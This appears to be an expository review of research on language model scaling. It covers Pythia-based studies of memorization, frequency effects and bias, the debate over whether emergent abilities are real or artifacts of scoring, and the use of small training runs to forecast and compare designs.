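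The last column shows why recall is so low. The 70M model memorized about a fifth as many sequences as the 12B model, so its recall could not exceed about a fifth, and it came close to that limit. Small models mostly memorize a subset of what the large one memorizes. The total number of memorized sequences grows quite steadily with model size, but a yes-or-no test on a small model cannot show which additional sequences a larger model will memorize. A graded measure, such as how close the small model comes to reproducing a passage, might do better.

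In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier and more gradual signs of memorization. For each of several Pythia models, they sampled 128 sequences, half of which the model had memorized by the end of training, and tracked the loss on them across checkpoints. In the 1B model, the loss on memorized sequences with more than five copies in the training text separated from the loss on comparable unmemorized ones by step 256. For memorized sequences with five copies or fewer, the losses separated by step 1,000.

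The result for rare sequences probably has an explanation other than memorization, although Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorization happens very early. By step 1,000 the model has processed 0.7 percent of its training text, so even a sequence with five copies has at most a 3.5 percent chance of having appeared. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than memory of the sequence itself, such as how predictable the text is. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) separates the two by comparing the change in a model's performance on a batch of training text with the change over the same period on text the model never trained on. The difference estimates memorization, provided that performance on both would have changed in parallel if the model had not trained on the batch.

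Eichin and colleagues also used the checkpoints to simulate single training updates and measure their effect on each sequence. Updates on other text tended to raise the loss on frequently repeated sequences, which suggests that the model keeps partly forgetting them and needs the repetition to retain them. This effect was small for rare memorized sequences.

The standard test for memorization is fragile because a sequence fails if even one of 32 tokens is wrong. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the test on the published list of memorized sequences, between 10 and 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

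### Common numbers and rare ones

Language models tend to do better on questions about things their training text mentions often. Biderman and colleagues studied when in training this link appears and at what model size. They tested models from the deduplicated set on addition and multiplication, in questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", and counted how often the first number had occurred in the text up to each checkpoint. They also tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and counted the training sequences that mentioned all the main people, places or things in a question and its answer.

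"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" reports that the link between frequency and accuracy appears after step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and is largely absent from smaller ones. The table gives the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers. Each prompt included four worked examples.

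| Step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The large and small models clearly differ, but the table doesn't show exactly when the gap emerged. Its checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, and the gap was already around 30 points in both of the larger models at step 39,000. The gap also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, it never exceeded 11 points in the 2.8B model and ended at 4.

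Some of the pattern follows from accuracy alone. A model that gets almost every multiplication wrong cannot show a large gap between common and rare numbers, so a large gap can appear only after it has learned to do some multiplications correctly. Common numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are also the easiest to multiply by, which would produce a gap even if frequency had no effect. This objection applies less to TriviaQA, where accuracy also rose during training mainly in the larger models. Biderman and colleagues call the link between frequency and accuracy an emergent property of larger models, though the use of that term is disputed. A formula that contains only N and D does not account for how often a particular number or fact occurs in the text.

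### Changing the pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues observed finished runs in the first two case studies, but for the third they changed the training text and repeated part of the run. They used four models trained on deduplicated text, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They restarted each model from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7 percent) before the end and trained it on the same remaining text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21 percent) with this change. Everything else stayed the same, so they could attribute any difference to the pronouns.

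The Pythia paper measured gender bias with two tests. WinoBias counts how often the model picks the stereotyped pronoun for a person with a given occupation, such as a librarian. CrowS-Pairs counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence. Bias fell on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model went from mostly picking the stereotyped pronoun to mostly picking the other one.

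A model can score lower on WinoBias without losing its stereotypes. A score of 0.5 counts as unbiased, but a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of each pronoun. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained the smaller Pythia models with different random seeds and found that bias scores, including those on CrowS-Pairs, differed widely between seeds. They suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. They used an older version of CrowS-Pairs and did not test WinoBias, so their concern applies only partly to the pronoun experiment. The change in that experiment went in the same direction across four model sizes, which is better evidence than any single score.

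To check for damage, the team used LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and found only a slight drop in performance. They did not report the loss on the Pile, but the average loss would barely move. Suppose masculine pronouns make up 1 percent of the tokens in ordinary text, and the retrained model's loss on each of them is 1 nat higher. If nothing else changed, the average loss would rise by 0.01 nats, about half the random variation between runs that Kaplan and colleagues reported. The Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for the original and retrained models because N and D are equal. Developers can therefore change a model's behaviour through its training text without much effect on the loss that scaling laws predict.

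### How the loss falls during a run

In the Chinchilla formula, more training text always lowers the loss. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, loss on the Pile began to rise late in training. Their final loss was on average about 8 percent higher than a scaling law fitted to the larger models predicted, and even their best checkpoints were about 4 percent above that prediction. The paper proposes that the cause is the small models' narrow width, which limits the probability distributions their output layer can produce over a large vocabulary.

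Task performance also fell for the 160M model trained on the full Pile, which answered 36.8 percent of LAMBADA items correctly at step 93,000 but only 32.8 percent at the end of training. The 12B model improved over the same period, from 68.4 to 70.5 percent.

The loss curve also has a bend near its start. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied this bend in six models of their own, with 14 million to 472 million parameters, and in two models from the public OLMo family. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looked like two straight lines that met after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps. They call this change loss deceleration and describe the loss after it as

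L = L_d × (t_d / T)^r

where T is the number of steps, t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at which the lines meet, and r is the slope of the later line. In the 14M model, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 11 percent before the bend and 1 percent after it. In the 472M model, the figures were about 15 and 2.4 percent.

A larger model can end with a lower loss either by reaching a lower loss before the slowdown or by improving faster afterwards. From the 14M to the 472M model, the loss at the slowdown, L_d, falls from 4.05 to 3.16 nats, and the fitted final loss falls from 3.86 to 2.77. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the larger model's advantage in final loss is already present at the slowdown.

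A power law that approaches a floor also flattens on logarithmic axes, so the shape of the curve does not by itself require a new phenomenon. Mircea and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor. The 2020 formula for size and training time adds a fixed amount for model size to a single power law in steps. For a 472M model, it gives a slope of about 0.21 between 1,000 and 5,000 steps and 0.04 between 10,000 and 100,000, close to the 0.23 and 0.035 that Mircea and colleagues measured. The match is worse for the 14M model, where the formula gives a later slope of 0.03 and they measured 0.013.

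Their measurements of individual tokens contribute more. As training continues, the loss improves on some tokens and gets worse on others. Mircea and colleagues measure how far these changes cancel out:

interference = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of their absolute sizes

If the loss falls by 0.3 nats on one token and rises by 0.2 on another, the net change is 0.1 out of a total of 0.5, so the interference is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. During the slowdown, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of change that did not cancel out fell tenfold, from about 0.5 to 0.05. The average size of the changes fell only by a factor of 1.5. After the slowdown, larger models had less interference, which fits their faster improvement.

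Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and propose it as the mechanism behind the slowdown. The calculation alone cannot establish a cause, because by definition the average change in loss equals the average size of the changes multiplied by one minus the interference. They also found that the parameter adjustments that would help different tokens increasingly opposed one another, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Training methods that reduce this opposition might lower the loss without a larger model, but Mircea and colleagues have not yet shown this.

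They also compared 1B and 7B OLMo checkpoints with the same loss, taking the 1B checkpoints from after the slowdown and the 7B checkpoints from before or during it. The smaller model usually did better on downstream tasks. In the 2020 experiments, models with equal loss also did about equally well on other kinds of text, but this apparently does not extend to task performance. The comparison does not isolate the reason, since the 1B model had also been trained on much more text by that point.

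### Ten runs of the same model

Pythia's original models have one training run for each size and version of the training text, so a chance feature of one run could look like an effect of size. To measure how much chance matters, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run had different initial parameters and a different order of the training text. With five existing runs, this made 50.

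Average accuracy varied little between most runs of the same size, but individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Between runs of the same size, it settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to only about 63 percent of questions, even if their size, training data and accuracy are equal.

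The timing of early learning was more consistent. Models of every size began to give better-than-random answers around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Much of the grammatical information in their internal representations appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A formula for the loss does not predict that models differing thirtyfold in size would share this timing.

In two of the ten 410M runs, the loss spiked during training and final accuracy was unusually low for the model's size. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify these runs from statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and spread, even using a pattern learned from smaller models. But they could not predict final accuracy reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much compute.

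Nobody has repeated this experiment for the larger Pythia models. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training 25 seeds of the whole suite would cost about $10 million in compute. The link between word frequency and accuracy appears only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so the evidence for when it emerges during training comes from a single run of each model.

### How far Pythia's results reach

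All the Pythia models use nearly the same Transformer design and were trained on the same English corpus, either in its original form or with duplicates removed. Comparing the two sets of models tests the effect of removing duplicates, but not the effect of changing the language, the mix of text or the architecture. The suite also stops at 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B has more than 30 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model and was trained on about 50 times as many tokens.

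The models are also far weaker than those of 2026. Without worked examples, the 12B model scores 32 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and 22 percent on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Guessing would give about 25 percent on either. Pythia's checkpoints can show how models learn grammar, simple arithmetic and common facts, but they show almost nothing about how a model learns to reason through a difficult problem, because none of the Pythia models learned to.

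## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) warned that a smoothly falling loss could hide changes in ability that look qualitative. This soon happened with GPT-3, whose loss followed the forecast but whose arithmetic did not improve steadily with size. A version with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent, according to figures quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

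*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." The score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, so nobody could have forecast the rise by extending the trend from smaller models. The link between word frequency and accuracy in the larger Pythia models would also count as emergent by this definition.

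### Jumps in published results

Wei and colleagues took their cases from earlier publications on GPT-3, Chinchilla, Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted each test score against training compute and looked for a flat stretch followed by a rise. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few worked examples and the model is not trained further. The table gives the smallest scale at which some of the abilities appeared.

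| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training on writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
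| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On TruthfulQA, the smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing, while the largest scored more than 20 percent above chance. GPT-3 did not beat guessing at any size, though the test's designers had chosen questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong.

The last row shows how easy it is to misread a flat curve. When GPT-3 failed at WiC, Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without either change. Its performance jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version.

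Wei and colleagues do not claim that an ability always appears at the same scale. Chinchilla did well on MMLU, the set of exam-style questions, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. The models in each family are also far apart in size. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of 13, so a score that climbed steadily between them would still look like a jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability p. If the answer counts only when every token is right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

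accuracy ≈ p^k

The loss per token is −ln p, so accuracy is also e^(−k × loss). The table applies this to an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first improvement removes three errors per answer and adds 11 points of accuracy, while the second removes one and a half and adds 49 points. The model improves throughout, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that it had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

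Multiple-choice tests distort the measurement of progress in a different way. A model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Raising that option's probability from 0.29 to 0.31 can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 may not change the score.

For this mechanism to produce a jump, the loss on the task has to fall much faster than the average loss on web text. If it fell only as fast as the average loss, with the 2020 exponent of 0.076, going from the first row of the table to the last would take nearly 10¹⁵ times as many parameters. GPT-3's arithmetic improved over a far smaller range of sizes. Researchers therefore cannot calculate p from the laws for average loss and have to measure it on the task itself.

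Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and with enough of them, every model did better than chance. A short test can make a weak ability look absent, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

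"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, to study models that could not be queried. Over 92 percent of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two measures, exact match with the right answer and the multiple-choice score. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the results used those measures. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped with model size, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The paper also describes image networks in which a suitably strict measure produced artificial "emergent abilities."

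### When partial credit is no use

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) objects to the mirage argument on the grounds that a smooth measure is not always the relevant one. A program that fails to run is useless even if most of its tokens are right, and someone worried about dangerous abilities needs to know when a model can complete a task.

Partial credit can also reward an answer that is far from correct. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, which gets only one token wrong but puts the sum off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plot their smooth accuracy curves on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10 to 100 percent look modest. That objection is weaker, because a large rise can still be predictable if the points lie on a regular curve.

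The formula can explain a jump afterwards, but a researcher could have used it to forecast accuracy from small models only by choosing the task in advance and measuring p precisely. For a ten-token answer, increasing p from 0.90 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 35 to 60 percent. Wei and colleagues had already checked the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near random. They noted that this did not allow them to predict where the scores would start rising sharply.

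Scores on some tasks still rise sharply with model size when answers can earn partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four such tasks from Wei and colleagues' analysis, including French–English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

### Comparing models at equal loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspected that size was the wrong quantity to plot test scores against. A small model trained on a lot of text can have a lower loss than a large one trained on little, so they compared models at equal loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against training loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve.

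On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats and then began to climb. Two of these four were exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval), and two were sets of school maths problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues suggest these tests are harder than the rest.

To answer the mirage argument, they rescored both exams with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score started improving earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not reflect ability. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that gives each of them 0.25 scores

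0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and lower is better. Now take a model that also knows nothing but is overconfident, and puts 0.7 on an option at random and 0.1 on each of the others. Its average score is 1.02. By becoming less confident it can improve to 0.75 without learning any answers. In Du and colleagues' models, the score did not get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore good evidence of growing ability only below the value for uniform guessing, a check that the LaMDA result would need too.

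"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model can have an emergent ability if it is trained for long enough.

### How a smooth loss can produce a sudden score

Du and colleagues combine the threshold with an ordinary scaling law. Let η be the threshold and rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. Then

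score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss L falls. For a fixed amount of data, the loss depends on model size:

L(N) = E + (N₀ / N)^α

N₀ is a constant that sets the coefficient. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N* = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

This illustration uses the published Chinchilla constants and assumes unlimited data and a loss threshold of 2.2, although that threshold comes from a different collection of text. It also assumes that the score rises in proportion to how far the loss has fallen below 2.2, and would reach 100 at the irreducible loss of 1.69.

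| Parameters | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.38 | 0 |
| 100 million | 2.46 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 2.04 | 31 |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 68 |

As models get larger, the loss falls by less and less at each step, while the score stays at zero until about 340 million parameters and then rises quickly. The rise is continuous, but it looks like a sudden jump when the models compared are ten times apart in size.

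The model size at which an ability appears, N*, becomes harder to predict as the ability's loss threshold gets closer to the irreducible loss. In this example, lowering the threshold from 2.20 to 2.15 raises N* by about a third, but lowering it from 1.90 to 1.85 more than doubles N*, from 4.6 to 10 billion parameters.

Fewer models support the thresholds than support the finding that loss predicts scores. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Their scores fell on the same curves, but none of the models had a low enough loss to do clearly better than guessing on the four hard tests. The threshold of 2.2 therefore comes from three training runs on one mixture of text. It cannot be applied to another model family, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the text.

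Models with the same loss can differ in ability. Mircea and colleagues found that a 1B OLMo model usually did better on downstream tasks than a 7B model with the same loss. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who gave Llama 2 7B further training in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. For each language, they trained one version only on the new language and another on a mixture with 20 percent English. The two versions predicted held-out text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. Training without English had damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

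### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Du and colleagues report thresholds but don't explain what causes them. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that average performance can stay flat when performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the weaker models did on them. As training compute grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose.

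Suppose the score on easy questions goes from 50 to 60 and back to 50, while the score on hard questions goes from 20 to 10 and back to 20. The average stays at 35 throughout. If both scores then rise by 20 points, the average jumps to 55 after showing no progress.

Wu and Lo think models get worse on some hard questions because they first learn a misleading shortcut. One question asks which way heat does not flow. The weaker models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18 and gave a higher probability to one that would have been right without the "not". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "not" does worse on this question than one that guesses.

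Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar opposing trends, of varying strength. On the paper's own continuous measure, performance on Persian reading questions improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems still rose sharply. The choice of scoring measure therefore explains only some of the jumps.

Fitting the easy and hard questions separately also gave better forecasts than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the average. But Wu and Lo identified the point of take-off by eye, from results that included the stronger models, so a forecaster with results from only the weaker models would not know where it was. Wu and Lo also chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the trends, so their method has not yet been tested on unseen results.

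### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict an ability while every available model still scores at random. They fine-tuned weak models, training them further on examples of the task, and scores began to rise above chance at a higher loss than with prompting alone. With more examples, even weaker models began to score above chance.

They described the relation as

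η(M) = k × (log M)^a + c

where M is the number of fine-tuning examples, η is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and k, a and c are fitted constants. To forecast the take-off point without fine-tuning, they reduced M to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the constants to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public model family, with 3 billion parameters. They then compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion on four tests, including MMLU and the English maths problems.

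All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true take-off point, the margin Snell and colleagues had set for success. That margin is fairly wide, since in the Chinchilla illustration above, lowering the threshold by 0.1 nats would nearly double the model size at which the ability appears.

The team also tested how early the method works by leaving out the stronger 3B checkpoints. On MMLU and the maths problems, models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the take-off could forecast it. On the other two tests, the forecast required models trained with about half the compute. By the estimates of Epoch AI and of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so forecasting across a fourfold increase covers only a small part of the gap between two generations.

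Snell and colleagues also forecast performance on APPS, a hard set of programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They estimated that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this estimate would require a larger model trained on that data. The method requires a known task with training examples, so it cannot predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

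### Jumps that depend on the random seed

All of these studies treat a model's score as a fixed result of its size, loss or compute. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the score is due to chance. They trained 200 small Transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. The training sequences had up to 35 digits, and the test sequences had 40.

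At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the others mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the models' chances of success are 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent. There is a 68 percent chance that they will fail up to some size and succeed from then on. An ordinary scaling plot would then show a clean jump, but its position would depend on luck.

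Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the clusters. They replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. They also found a minimum size for success. One-layer models never succeeded at the longer additions, however wide they were, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

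For a test closer to real language models, the team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10 percent, some copies still scored close to zero and others scored 25 percent or more. From about 20 percent up, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently reached that level with only 10 percent.

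Since guessing gives 25 percent, this experiment mostly measures whether a model learns to reply with one of the four options. It gives little evidence about whether chance also determines if a model learns the answers. Resetting part of a trained model takes less compute than training it from scratch, but it is only a substitute. The addition models were also tiny.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a reason for the randomness, using the ten runs available for each of the smaller Pythia models. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs. (Attention is the part of a Transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use for a prediction.) A model may learn such a pattern early, late or not at all, while its average loss falls smoothly.

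### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Berti and colleagues' survey, updated with work from 2026, mostly supports the view that some jumps are real. Besides the studies by Du and Zhao, it cites Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. The models began to learn the facts in the biographies only when these made up more than a certain share of the data. Below that share, they memorized almost none, even after seeing each biography thousands of times. The loss also changed sharply, which no choice of scoring threshold could have caused. Gu and colleagues attribute the change to limited capacity. They argue that a model uses its parameters for whatever lowers the loss most, so it starts learning rare facts only past a certain point.

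The survey also cites contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed the scores of 1,186 public models on six tests and of 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This shows that scores on a typical benchmark do not jump across the whole population of models. It is weaker evidence about individual families, because models with different training text may improve suddenly at different sizes, and pooling them would make many separate jumps look like a gradual rise.

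Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whom the survey follows, argue that no curve of test scores can show emergence in the sense used in physics and biology. They say researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Yang and colleagues (2025) found a candidate mechanism in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. These models turn tokens into abstract symbols, work out the rule that relates them, and convert the result back into a token. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked a robust version of the first step, but GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed have not been examined this way.

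Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the disputes over measures and loss thresholds are irrelevant, because abilities that arise from the interaction of many simple units are emergent by nature. That definition may be reasonable, but it does not help predict when an ability will appear. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes emergent abilities as important but their suddenness as contested.

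### What to expect from a larger model

Suppose every model a developer has trained scores zero on some task. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about this task, the models are making measurable progress that the scores don't show. The developer could detect it, and anticipate the later rise in accuracy, by measuring the probabilities of the correct tokens or by asking thousands of questions instead of a hundred. If the largest model's accuracy on ten-token answers is really 0.1 percent, and the loss on them halves with each tenfold increase in size, the next three tenfold increases will raise accuracy to about 3, 18 and 42 percent.

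Du and colleagues describe tasks on which scores improve only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. For such a task, scores from models that haven't reached the threshold show no trend to extrapolate, even under a continuous measure. A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss, but the developer doesn't know the threshold until some model has crossed it, though fine-tuning may reveal it a little earlier. Without knowing the threshold, the developer can say only that the ability might appear, even if existing models score zero.

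If chance determines which training runs succeed, the developer should forecast a probability of success instead of a score. One failed run is then weak evidence of what models of that size can do. If each run has a 40 percent chance of success, three runs will all fail about one time in five, and a developer needs six runs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Developers can afford six runs of a small model but rarely of their largest. Nobody has yet trained a very large model enough times to measure how much its abilities depend on the random seed.

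## Using small training runs to choose between designs

Developers can do many small training runs but can usually train their largest model only once, and they have to choose its optimizer, architecture and training text beforehand. They usually train each candidate design at several small scales, fit a curve to each design's losses, extend the curves to the planned compute budget, and choose the design with the lowest predicted loss there. Comparing the designs at only one small scale takes less compute, but it assumes that the best design at that scale will also be best at the planned budget.

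### What a small difference in loss is worth

Suppose the loss falls as C^−0.05, and a new optimizer lowers it by 2 percent at every budget. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply the budget by a factor k, where

k^−0.05 = 0.98

k = 0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5

With a compute exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent lower loss is equivalent to about 1.5 times the compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a quicker approximation, which divides the relative change in loss by the exponent. That gives 0.02 / 0.05, or 40 percent more compute.

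As the loss nears its floor, lowering it by a given percentage takes a larger increase in compute. At Gopher's compute budget, the re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives a best loss of 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Lowering the total by 2 percent would remove a quarter of the reducible part, and doing that through compute alone would take about five times the compute budget.

Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C). The new design needs only C / f(C) operations to match the old design trained with C operations. If the new design changes only the coefficient, f is the same at every budget. If it changes the exponent, f grows or shrinks with the budget.

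### Two curves that cross

Let x be the compute relative to a small test. Design A has a loss of x^−0.050 and design B a loss of 1.03 x^−0.055, in units of A's loss in the test. B is 3 percent worse in the test, but its curve is steeper. The two are equal when

x^0.005 = 1.03

x = 1.03^200 ≈ 370

| Compute relative to the test | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|
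| 1 | 1.000 | 1.030 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.89 |
| 10⁴ | 0.631 | 0.621 | 1.35 |
| 10⁶ | 0.501 | 0.482 | 2.05 |

A developer who tested both designs only at x = 1 would reject B, which would be the wrong choice for any run with more than 370 times the compute. Testing at one scale is enough to measure a difference in coefficients if the exponents are equal, but it gives no information about the exponents.

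Testing both designs at two scales still leaves the crossing point very uncertain. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the difference in exponents changes the ratio of the two losses by only 2.3 percent. If each of the four measured losses has an independent error of 0.5 percent, the estimated difference in exponents is 0.005 ± 0.002. Even if B's 3 percent disadvantage were known exactly, the crossing could then lie anywhere from about 60 to 34,000 times the test compute.

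### How well a fitted curve predicts a larger model

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and GPT-3, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. For each family, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller models' losses and used the fit to predict the largest model's loss.

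At best, the fitted curves typically predicted the largest model's loss with an error of about 4 percent. They were useful, since assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent. But by the C^−0.05 rule, reducing the loss by 4 percent takes about 2.3 times the compute, which is a larger gain than most individual improvements provide. Comparisons between designs may be more accurate than this suggests, because two curves that are wrong in the same direction can still rank the designs correctly.

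Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a scaling law, and the models can be small. In the Pythia family, a law fitted to smaller models reliably predicted the loss of one 34 times as large. But a single unusual run can spoil the fit. Adding Pythia's 2.8B model made the forecast worse, and cross-validation (testing the fit on models left out of it) did not identify such runs in advance. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to train more sizes, each with its own random seed, rather than to repeat one size.

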